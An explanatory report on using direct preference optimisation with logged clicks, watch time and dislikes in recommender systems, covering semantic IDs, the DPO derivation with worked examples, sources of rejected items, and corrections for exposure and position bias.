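# Preference Optimisation from Logged User Feedback in Recommender Systems

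## What do recommender systems log, and what is preference optimisation?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as videos, products, songs or news stories, to show a user next from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Each time it shows something, it logs what it showed and what the user did. Engineers train the next version on these logs, which provide most of what the system learns about its users.

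Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a model on comparisons in which one output is better than another for a particular person and situation. Developers of language models use it to improve chatbot answers based on people's judgements of them. Since 2024 recommender engineers have borrowed it, especially direct preference optimisation (DPO), and they build many of their comparisons from clicks and watch time. These are a different kind of evidence from considered judgements, even though the method seems a natural fit for recommenders, which ranked things by preference long before chatbots existed.

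### From the catalogue to the screen

Most large recommenders work in stages, an arrangement that Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) call retrieve-and-rank in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*. A retrieval stage narrows the whole catalogue to a manageable set of candidates. It typically represents the user and every item as vectors (lists of numbers) in one shared space and selects the items nearest to the user. A ranking model then scores the candidates more carefully, and the top few appear on the screen. Many systems add a pre-ranking stage in between. Later stages cannot recover an item that an earlier stage missed, so the quality of each stage limits how well the next can perform, as Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *OneRec*.

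A newer kind of system, the generative recommender, produces the identifier of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) describes the model as predicting identifiers instead of scoring the full catalogue, as older systems do. This requires identifiers that carry some information, which traditional ones don't. In *IDs That Mean Something*, Li, Salah and colleagues (2026) give the example of "movie #4200", an arbitrary integer from which a model can infer nothing about movie #4201 or about a new film with no viewers yet.

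Semantic IDs are the replacement. In Rajput and colleagues' method, a text model turns an item's title, price, brand and category into a vector, and an encoder compresses it. The system finds the closest match to the compressed vector in a codebook of 256 reference vectors and records its number. It then subtracts the match, finds the closest match to the remainder in a second codebook, and repeats the process with a third. The result is a short code such as (7, 1, 4) that runs from coarse to fine, so an item coded (10, 21, 35) should resemble (10, 21, 40) more than (10, 23, 32). Three codebooks of 256 entries give about 16.8 million combinations, and a fourth number distinguishes items that share the same code.

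A new item gets a sensible identifier from its content before anyone has clicked on it. Some detail is lost, however, and *From Interests to Semantic IDs* cites a finding that an item's closest neighbours can change substantially when its vector is converted into a code. According to Li and colleagues, Google, Kuaishou (a large Chinese short-video app) and Meta also use these codes in conventional ranking models. The generative use matters more for preference optimisation because a model that generates codes one at a time gives every item a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its codes. DPO operates on this probability.

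### What a log contains

*VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that the Russian social network VK has released from its short-video service. Each row records one video shown to one user, with the place (feed or search), the device, the seconds watched, and whether the user liked, disliked, shared or bookmarked it. The invented entry below follows the same pattern but adds positions and a "not interested" button, and it covers a whole request rather than one video. User 48213 opened the home page on an Android phone on Tuesday at 21:40, and the system showed four thumbnails.

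| Position | Item shown | Click | Seconds watched | Like | "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pasta recipe (90 s) | yes | 84 | no | no |
| 2 | Football highlights (60 s) | no | 0 | no | no |
| 3 | Street prank (40 s) | yes | 40 | no | yes |
| 4 | Guitar lesson (300 s) | no | 0 | no | no |

Clicks and seconds watched are implicit feedback, behaviour that engineers interpret as preference. The system collects it automatically, with no extra effort from the user. Which behaviour is informative depends on the screen layout. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, explain that on Kuaishou's two-column page of thumbnails, a click is the critical sign of interest. In the app's full-screen feed, videos start by themselves, so there is no click to record and the system has to use viewing time instead.

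Likes and "not interested" clicks are explicit feedback, which users give deliberately. Explicit feedback is scarce, and negative feedback is scarcer still. VK's log covers about 40.8 billion showings over six months. It has a watch time for every showing, a like for about 2.9%, and a dislike for roughly one in 3,400. Negative feedback looks less rare when counted by user. In Kuaishou data from 2022, *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) finds that about 29% of users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once within a month. Even so, an engineer who wants a training signal for every recommendation will end up using watch time, despite its faults.

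The logs also record exposure, meaning which items the system showed. User 48213 responded in some way to four videos and not at all to the millions of others. In VK's data, the average user saw around 4,000 of nearly 20 million videos, or about 0.02%. An earlier version of the recommender chose those videos because it predicted they would do well, so they are not a random sample. To learn how users react to videos a recommender would not have chosen, Gao and colleagues had Kuaishou's system replace some recommended videos with random ones for two weeks, without telling users, and collected about 1.2 million reactions. Few platforms will do this often, because random videos are mostly bad recommendations.

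*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the original setting for DPO, in which a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller reads both and picks one. The table records no such comparison between the pasta recipe and the guitar lesson. User 48213 may never have scrolled as far as position 4, or may like guitar lessons but not want one at 21:40. They clicked on two videos, so the entry has no single winner, and one of those clicks ended in a complaint. Whole lists are no easier to compare because, as Deng and colleagues note, a recommender usually has one chance to display results for each request, so nobody knows what this user would have done with four other thumbnails. An engineer therefore has to make assumptions to construct "chosen" and "rejected" pairs from such a log.

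### Policies, rewards and experiments

Preference optimisation borrows terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. A policy is the recommender seen as a set of probabilities, which training adjusts. For user 48213 on a Tuesday evening, it might assign 2% to the pasta recipe, 0.1% to the guitar lesson, and divide the rest among all the other items.

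A reward model is a second model that predicts a score for an output, such as how long a particular user would watch a given list. It can score lists that no user has seen, but its predictions get worse the further an output lies from the data it learned from. Training therefore uses a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and the objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring outputs.

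The company can run an A/B test to find out whether the new policy is better. It assigns users at random to the old version or the new one, runs both for some days, and compares the averages. Randomisation makes this far stronger evidence than a replay of old logs, but the test only covers what the company chose to measure. For example, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) report experiments on YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. One change to the training method produced no significant difference in watch time but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, which they took as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. A later change raised watch time by 0.85% while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%, and they counted that as a better experience too. Either interpretation may be right, but both measures count behaviour, so they can't establish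 whether users had a better experience.

This report distinguishes engagement, momentary satisfaction and long-term user welfare. Engagement is user behaviour that a log can count, such as clicking, watching and coming back. Momentary satisfaction is how a user judges an item while watching it or just afterwards. Long-term user welfare is how well the system serves a person over time, according to their own considered judgement or measures of their well-being.

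In the invented entry, the street prank has a perfect engagement score because the user watched all 40 seconds, but the "not interested" suggests that satisfaction was low. The entry contains no information about welfare. "Long-term" in engineering papers can also mean a much shorter period than readers would guess. In the YouTube system, the long-term reward adds up activity over 4 to 10 hours.

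### From pairwise ranking to DPO

Recommender researchers were training on preference pairs well before anyone aligned a chatbot. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) dates from 2009, and Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, set it out in a copy they posted online three years later. They were attacking a common shortcut of the time, which labelled every item a user had bought or viewed as 1 and everything else as 0. The zeros include all the items that the system is supposed to recommend in future, so a model that fitted its training data perfectly would have nothing left to recommend. BPR asks for less. It assumes only that a user prefers an item they viewed, *i*, to an item they did not, *j*, and it adjusts the model's scores *x* to make

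$$\ln \sigma(x_{ui} - x_{uj})$$

as large as possible, summed over many such pairs, with a further term to prevent overfitting. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that user *u* prefers *i*. The absolute scores drop out and only the gap counts.

Applied to user 48213, BPR would learn to rank both the pasta recipe and the street prank above the guitar lesson and every other video this person has never opened, because it treats all views alike. It would learn no preference between the recipe and the prank. Rendle and colleagues acknowledged that items without feedback include both things the user doesn't want and things the user hasn't come across, a problem that later methods inherit.

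The YouTube work addressed a different problem, that of learning from data selected by earlier recommenders. Chen and colleagues trained a policy over millions of videos with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of actions in proportion to the reward that followed them. The algorithm assumes that the policy being trained also chose the actions, but YouTube's logs came from a mixture of earlier systems.

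Their small simulation has ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that shows the worst item most often and the best one least. Uncorrected training on that log settles on a policy that picks each item in proportion to its value times how often the old policy showed it. The best and worst items therefore get the same probability, about 4.5% each, and the middling items get the highest. To correct this, each logged example is weighted by the new policy's probability of choosing that item divided by the old policy's, so that rarely shown items count for more. With those weights, training finds the best item however unevenly the old policy showed the items.

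The correction is harder to apply in production. YouTube had no record of the old probabilities, so it estimated them with another model. Very large weights also made training unstable, so the engineers capped them. When they lifted the cap, watch time fell by 0.52%. Training on data that another policy collected is called off-policy learning, and it is still an active area of research. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also deals with a system that can learn only from sessions an earlier policy produced.

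Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO for language models in 2023. The standard method at the time was to fit a reward model to human comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it, which took a lot of compute and was often unstable. They showed that, under the usual assumptions, DPO can skip both steps and train the policy directly on the comparisons as a classification problem. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO has the same form as BPR, but replaces BPR's preference score with the log of the policy's probability relative to the reference policy's.

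Their system is also an early example of preference optimisation applied to a language model that outputs the recommended item's title, one of the three places where recommenders now use the method. The prompt contains the user's history and a list of candidates. The chosen output is the title of the item the user actually picked next, and the rejected outputs are titles drawn at random, which the user may never have seen.

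Preference optimisation also enters recommender systems through generative recommenders, which output a semantic ID or a list of them. OneRec, which Kuaishou deployed in its main feed, is the industrial example that most later work refers to. It uses a reward model to select the preference pairs.

The remaining place is a supporting language model, which writes search queries, calls tools, judges candidate items or describes the user for a conventional system, but never picks the final list. In *Direct Preference Optimization for LLM-Enhanced Recommendation Systems*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2024) have a language model write ten different summaries of a user's taste. They give each summary to an ordinary re-ranking model as extra input and check how well the resulting ranking matches what the user went on to like. The summary that produces the best ranking becomes the chosen output and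 the one that produces the worst becomes the rejected output, without users ever reading or comparing the summaries.

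## How does direct preference optimisation learn from a logged choice?

Each DPO training example consists of a situation, an output the person chose and an output they rejected. An engineer could build one from the invented log entry for user 48213. The situation, *x*, is the user's viewing history and the details of the request. The chosen output, A, is the pasta recipe they clicked, and the rejected output, B, is the football clip in the next position, which they did not click. Calling B "rejected" is a guess, but suppose that the user looked at both and preferred the recipe.

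Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the older reinforcement learning method, and their derivation shows where DPO makes assumptions about the person choosing.

### From rewards to probabilities

Suppose every item has a reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), that measures how much a user in situation *x* wants item *y*. Nobody can observe it. The policy π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the recommender picks *y* in that situation, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the reference policy's probability for the same item. The older method looks for the policy that maximises

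$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The expectation is the average reward of the items the policy would pick. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's picks, so it equals zero when the two policies agree. Beta (β) sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

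This problem has an exact solution. With some rearrangement, maximising the objective becomes the same as minimising the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical, so the best policy is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each item's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the item's reward, then divides by the total, *Z*(*x*), so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.02 and B 0.04, and A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, A's odds against B rise by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, so A goes from half as likely as B to about 1.4 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the two items' reference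 probabilities hardly matter.

An engineer can't use the formula directly. The rewards are unknown, and *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible output, which is expensive to estimate for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

If a policy is the best one for some reward, an item's reward is reflected in the factor by which the policy raises or lowers that item's probability relative to the reference. The logarithm of this factor is the item's log-ratio.

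### From a choice to a loss

To connect rewards with behaviour, DPO uses a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a user offered A and B picks A:

$$P(A\succ B\,|\,x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

The function σ is the same logistic function as in BPR. When the two items have equal rewards, the user picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the user picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Under this model, people sometimes pick the item they like less, and they do so more often when the two rewards are close.

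Only the difference between the rewards matters here, and the awkward term β ln *Z*(*x*) is the same for both items, so it cancels. What remains are probabilities that the engineer can read off two models. The DPO loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the user's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(A|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(B|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B|x)}\right]\right)$$

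Here π_θ is the policy being trained, with parameters θ. The difference in square brackets is the log-ratio margin. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over all pairs.

Because of the cancellation, the data can't determine the absolute level of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the rewards of all items in the same situation changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The reward implied by DPO can therefore rank the recipe against the football clip for user 48213, but it can't establish whether either was any good. If all four thumbnails on a page were bad and the user clicked one, that item would still count as preferred.

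### A worked example, and what beta does

The same reference policy gives A a probability of 0.02 and B 0.04. If the current policy gives each item 0.03 partway through training, A's log-ratio is ln(0.03/0.02), or 0.405, and B's is ln(0.03/0.04), or −0.288. The margin is A's log-ratio minus B's, which is ln 2, or 0.693.

With β = 1, the modelled probability that the user prefers A is σ(0.693), or 2/3, and the loss is −ln(2/3), or 0.405. With β = 0.1, the same policy gives a probability of about 0.517 and a loss of 0.659. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693 for any β.

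DPO treats the current policy as favouring A, even though it is equally likely to show either item, because the reference policy favoured B and the current policy has shifted towards A.

DPO models a 90% preference for A over B when β times the margin reaches ln 9, about 2.2. With β = 1, the policy must multiply the reference's odds of A against B by 9. With β = 0.1, it must multiply them by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. With a small beta, the policy must therefore move much further from the reference to model the same preference, which is why engineers describe a small beta as a loose hold on the reference.

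Chen and colleagues, who trained a language model to output item titles, tried β values of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 on LastFM music data and settled on 1. They used three rejected items per example instead of one. Low values reduced accuracy and made the model more likely to name something outside the candidate list, a sign that it was losing what it had learnt earlier. Very high values stopped it from learning the ranking.

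Beta also affects how strongly popular items benefit. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, worked out the best policy when the chosen items come from a log and the rejected ones come from random draws. If *p*(*y*|*x*) is how often *y* is the chosen item in situation *x*, and *q*(*y*|*x*) is how often the engineer draws it as a rejected item, then

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

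If the random draws treat all items equally and users choose one item twice as often as another, direct preference optimisation multiplies the ratio of the first item's probability to the second's in the reference policy by 2 at β = 1 and by 1,024 at β = 0.1.

To test this, they asked a language model to recommend films or books without any user history, from 100 items divided into five popularity groups. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to output the items users picked, slightly favoured the most popular group. With DPO, nearly all of the recommendations came from that group. The effect is easiest to see without user histories. In normal use, *p* depends on the user, so "popular" means popular with people who have similar histories.

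### Which pairs move the model most

Training changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which engineers find from the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(A|x)-\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(B|x)\right]$$

where *m* is the log-ratio margin. The square bracket contains a push to make A more likely and a push to make B less likely. The factor σ(−β*m*) is the weight of the pair, and it equals one minus the modelled probability of the user's choice. The table shows its value for several possible current policies, with β = 1 and the same reference policy as before.

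| Current A | Current B | Margin | Modelled preference for A | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | −1.386 | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.693 | 0.67 | 0.405 | 0.33 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.386 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.01 | 2.773 | 0.94 | 0.061 | 0.06 |

The model learns most from pairs that its implied reward ranks in the wrong order, as in the top row, and little from pairs it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make a language model degenerate.

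Giving more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the label is sensible when the labels are clean. Logged labels are less clean, and the mismatch can arise because the label is wrong. If user 48213 loves football and chose the recipe by accident, a model that has learnt their taste well will score the recipe far below the other item, and the pair will get a high weight.

### Why the chosen item can become less likely

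The fourth row of the table has a lower loss than the third, even though the probability of the chosen item has fallen from 0.02 in the reference policy to 0.002, because the loss depends only on the margin and the rejected item has fallen further. Probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02 for A and B give the same loss as 0.004 and 0.002, or 0.0004 and 0.0002. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as underspecified because the solutions with the same loss form a line that runs down to zero for both items.

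Training often makes both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this happening in a small language model, Pythia-410M, even as the gap between the two probabilities improved. In the runs that *3D-Properties* (2024) plots, chosen answers became more likely early in training and less likely later.

This happens partly because the margin is calculated from logarithms of probabilities, so a given change in probability affects it more when the probability is small. Raising A from 0.02 to 0.03 adds 0.41 to the margin, while cutting B from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.69, and each further cut of the same size adds more. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) identifies this as the reason the rejected output comes to dominate training.

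The similarity between A and B also matters. A neural network uses the same parameters to calculate the probabilities of both, so lowering B's probability can lower A's too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unintentional Unalignment* by training language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training was between 0.21 and 0.96 in every case. In one case, they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 while "Yes" became much more likely. Their mathematical analysis predicts a larger fall when the model represents the two answers in similar ways, and tests on larger datasets supported this.

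Semantic IDs make a related problem easy to see. If the recipe has the code (7, 1, 4) and the rejected item is another cooking video coded (7, 1, 9), both probabilities contain the same factors for 7 and for 1, which cancel in the margin. Training on this pair then makes the model favour a final 4 over a final 9, but the loss does not penalise a fall in the total probability of items whose codes begin with (7, 1).

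Any probability that A and B lose must go to other items. In an experiment with a small Qwen language model, *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that some of the lost probability went to the answer that already had the highest probability, which was in neither the chosen nor the rejected set. A recommender could likewise promote a third video that user 48213 had given no opinion on.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is inevitable. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that some fall in the chosen outputs' probability is unavoidable. The average of ln(π_θ/π_ref) over the reference policy's own outputs is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. If supervised training has first fitted the reference to the chosen outputs, almost any later change lowers their average log-probability. That can't be the full explanation, since Razin and colleagues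 saw similar falls in models that had skipped the supervised stage. They also point out that a fall is harmless when the probability moves to equally good outputs, as when a recommender shifts it from one good pasta recipe to another.

The usual remedy is to add a likelihood term on real positives, meaning items that the user actually chose:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\ln\pi_\theta(A|x)$$

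The extra term, weighted by λ, is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, and it depends on the absolute probability of A. When that probability is 0.04, −ln π_θ(A|*x*) is 3.2, and when it is 0.0004, the term is 7.8, so two solutions with the same DPO loss now have different total losses. Gao and colleagues do something similar in stages, alternating a round of supervised training on logged items with a round of DPO.

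The likelihood term helps, but it may not be enough. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing pairs whose two answers the model represented too similarly prevented this drop better than adding a likelihood term did. Such filtering is hard to reconcile with how some recommenders are trained. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that deliberately select rejected items resembling the chosen one, to teach the model finer distinctions.

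### What the reference policy adds to Bayesian personalised ranking

Chen and colleagues explain that DPO and BPR coincide when the reference policy gives every item the same probability. The reference policy then cancels from the margin, and DPO becomes BPR with β ln π_θ as the preference score. Like DPO, Rendle and colleagues' update rule for BPR weights each pair by one minus the modelled probability of the user's choice.

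BPR and DPO can start training with different probabilities for the user's choice. Suppose an engineer applied BPR to the policy's log probabilities at the start of training, when A has probability 0.02 and B has 0.04. BPR would rank B above A, give the user's choice of A a probability of 1/3, and weight the pair at 2/3. DPO starts with a probability of 1/2 for the user's choice in every pair, however the reference ranked the items.

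As a result, DPO's loss can be fairly low even when the policy still has the two items in the wrong order. If A has risen to 0.025 and B has fallen to 0.035, DPO models a 59% preference for A, even though the policy is still more likely to show the football clip. This is useful when the reference policy contains a lot of good information, because one click on a recipe shouldn't overturn what the model learnt from millions of other choices. When the reference is biased, for example towards popular videos, DPO has more to correct and a weaker training signal for correcting it.

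BPR limits overfitting with a penalty that pulls the model's parameters towards zero, where the model contains no information about users or items. DPO instead keeps the policy near a model that already works, which for a language model includes being able to name real items from the list.

However, DPO keeps the model less close to the reference model than the original objective suggests. The KL penalty in that objective covers every possible output, whereas the DPO loss uses only the two items in each pair. The two are equivalent at the exact optimum with enough data to determine every reward, but a log that compares a tiny fraction of the catalogue doesn't provide enough. The probabilities of items that appear in no pair can therefore drift away from those of the reference model.

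Keeping the reference policy as a second model also takes computing time and memory. Ding and colleagues dropped it, following a language-model method called SimPO, which scores answers by their average log-probability and requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin. They report a 13% improvement in recommendation performance and less popularity bias. Their system also uses many more rejected items and adjusts the required margin for each, so we can't tell from the result what effect removing the reference policy had by itself. The result does suggest that a recommender can work without a reference policy.

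*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) notes that supervised fine-tuning considers only the target item, while DPO also uses the rejected one. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on film, book and music data, and DPO with a single rejected item did better overall than supervised training alone at picking the user's actual next item. The tests replayed old data, so they measure how well each model predicts logged behaviour.

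### Which assumptions does a recommendation log break?

The table sets out what the derivation assumes and how well a recommendation log fits.

| Assumption | Does a log satisfy it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The user considered both options | Often not | The user may not have noticed B, and many systems draw B from items the user never saw |
| Both options belong to the same situation | Only if they come from one request | *Z*(*x*) cancels only when *x* is identical for A and B |
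| Tastes are stable | Over short periods | A recipe that appeals before dinner may not appeal afterwards |
| Mistakes depend only on how close the rewards are | No | Position, thumbnails, autoplay and stray taps all affect clicks |
| Pairs are independent pieces of evidence | No | One click can supply many pairs |
| The compared outputs come from the reference policy | Rarely | Earlier recommenders chose what to show |

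If the first assumption fails, the data contains false negatives, which are items the user would have liked if they had seen them. The engineer controls whether the second assumption holds. If a pair combines Tuesday evening's recipe with a football clip skipped on Saturday morning, the two *Z* terms differ, and the loss ignores that difference.

In BPR, Rendle and colleagues already assumed that a user's ordering of any two items is independent of their ordering of any other two. If an engineer pairs one accidental click on a recipe with 20 rejected videos, the training data contains 20 errors that all favour the recipe.

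Rafailov and colleagues offer a partial remedy for the last assumption. When the model that produced the comparisons isn't available, they recommend first fitting the reference policy to the chosen outputs. Language-model recommenders are usually trained this way anyway, with supervised fine-tuning on users' actual next items before DPO.

DPO has more difficulty when circumstances change. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that DPO can amplify the influence of confounders, outside factors that affect both what users see and what they choose. A football tournament, for example, could fill the feed with football clips and also make people more likely to click on them. A model trained on data from that month may overestimate these users' lasting interest in football and perform worse once the tournament ends.

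Label noise is a problem even when a user's tastes don't change. In the Bradley–Terry model, a user who slightly prefers football will sometimes click on the recipe anyway. If the log contained the same choice many times, these clicks would average out and the margin would settle at a finite value. But a user rarely faces the same pair twice, and for a pair that appears once, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as DPO having an infinite target margin. In effect, DPO treats one click as evidence that user 48213 would always choose the recipe.

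Several variants set a finite target instead. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as correct with some probability, such as 0.9, and its loss for the pair is lowest when the modelled preference equals that probability. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target log-ratio margin of 1/(2β), which is 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1. Ding and colleagues describe a recommender method, RosePO, that softens its labels in the same way as cDPO.

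These changes limit the effect of random errors. They help much less with errors that consistently favour the same kind of item, such as extra clicks on whatever is in the top position, because more data reinforces those errors. They also don't determine what the label should be. An engineer would label user 48213's street prank as chosen when building pairs from watch time, but as rejected when building them from the "not interested" button.

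## Which items can be treated as rejected?

Calling the football clip "rejected" assumes that user 48213 looked at it and wanted it less than the pasta recipe. They may have scrolled past without looking, or liked both and had time for only one. The assumption can't be true for the millions of videos the system never showed them.

*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) models a click as *C* = *E* · *R*, where exposure *E* is 1 if the system showed the item and 0 if it didn't, and relevance *R* is not directly observed. When *E* is 0, *C* is 0 whether the user would have loved the item or hated it. Even when a user is shown an item and skips it, the skip is weak evidence of dislike. *CoNRec* (2026), a system for predicting what users will dislike, is based on the observation that a lack of positive feedback usually means neutrality.

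Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) that an item without a click may be one the user never saw, whereas the rejected answers used to train language models are typically wrong. Recommender developers therefore have more of a problem with false negatives, which are items treated as rejected that the user would have liked. DPO lowers the probability of these items.

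### Four sources of rejected items

An engineer can look for rejected items in four main places.

| Source | Example for user 48213 | What the model can learn | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random catalogue items | A lecture on tax law | Which broad kinds of item suit the user | The user might have liked it, though most random items are irrelevant |
| Items shown but skipped | The football clip | Distinctions among items an earlier system thought promising | The user may not have looked at it |
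| The model's own high-scoring errors | Another pasta recipe | Where its current ranking disagrees with the log | The user may like it as much as the chosen item |
| Explicit dislikes | The street prank | What to avoid | The tap may be accidental, or the complaint may concern only one feature |

Random items are easy to obtain and surprisingly hard to improve on. *DRanker* (2026) describes a ranking model for the Disney+ homepage that was trained with titles drawn at random from the catalogue as the rejected items. The developers also tried titles far from the user's interests, but these did worse because the model could already tell them apart from the preferred ones. The first release did not use titles that users had seen and not clicked, because joining the log of user actions to the much larger log of everything the service displayed would have taken too many resources.

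Skipped items are useful because they come from the same request as the chosen item, so the context is the same for both. *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders* (2026), which describes a customer-support recommender in production, calls the choice of negatives the most important modelling decision for its problem. It treats a product as a stronger negative when the customer took up nothing, and as a weaker one when the customer took up a different product offered alongside it. DPO has to use the weaker kind, because every pair needs a chosen item. This is a limited drawback, since a pair only represents a preference for A over B. A user who looked at both and took A has provided evidence of that preference, whether or not they disliked B.

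Some teams take rejected items from earlier in the recommendation pipeline. *Not All Candidates are Created Equal* (2026) uses articles that a later ranking stage on a Chinese news platform placed low, and Kuaishou's OneRec uses a reward model to choose rejected outputs. In both cases, the label can reflect another model's score for an item that no user saw.

Explicit dislikes are the most direct evidence. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) gives "Too sweet for my taste" as an example of a complaint that non-clicks cannot convey. However, dislikes are rare and contain some noise. *Shape Your Feed* (2026), which tests a feed that users can steer with written feedback, notes that its counts of dismissals and dislikes include unintentional ones. Such mistakes are hard to correct because, according to *CoNRec*, most systems permanently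 remove a disliked item, so the user cannot react to it again.

Dislikes can also contradict other signals. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* finds videos in Kuaishou's data that users watched for a long time and still flagged as unwanted. Training on dislikes may show no benefit in offline tests because, as *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2026) explains, the standard ranking metrics give a disliked item the same score as an unseen one when labels record only click or no click.

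### Correcting for exposure and position

Even the chosen items in a log depend on what an earlier system showed, a distortion called exposure bias. Suppose a recommender handles 1,000 similar requests. It shows video A in 900 of them and gets 90 clicks, and it shows video B in the other 100 and gets 20. A looks more than four times as popular by raw clicks, even though its click rate is 10%, compared with 20% for B.

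Inverse propensity weighting corrects for it by dividing each click by the item's propensity, the probability that the system showed it:

$$\text{A: } \frac{90}{0.9}=100 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{20}{0.1}=200$$

These are estimates of how many clicks each video would have received if the system had shown it in all 1,000 requests. The estimates are right on average if the propensities are correct. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) applies such weights to BPR, and an engineer could weight DPO pairs the same way.

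The same method handles position bias, the tendency of users to look at the top of a list more than the bottom. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) developed it for search results in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. Here the propensity is the probability that a user looks at a given position. If everyone looks at position 1 and a quarter of users look at position 4, a click at position 4 counts four times as much as a click at position 1.

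Weighting the clicks does not show which unclicked items users saw. For example, a video might be shown 100 times at position 4, with 25 users looking at it and five of them clicking. Of the 95 showings without a click, only 20 come from users who looked and decided against it. If an engineer labels all 95 as rejections, 75 of the labels (79%) come from users who never looked at the video.

The correction also adds variance. In the example, each click on A counts as 1.1 clicks and each click on B as 10. B could easily get five fewer clicks by chance, which would reduce its estimate by 50. Five fewer clicks on A would reduce A's estimate by about 6. The standard error is about 10 for A and 44 for B. If the system had shown B only 10 times and got two clicks, B's estimate would still be 200, but its standard error would be about 141.

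Capping the weights, as YouTube's engineers did, limits this but brings back some of the bias. A cap of 5 would cut B's estimate to 100, the same as A's, and hide the difference the method was meant to detect.

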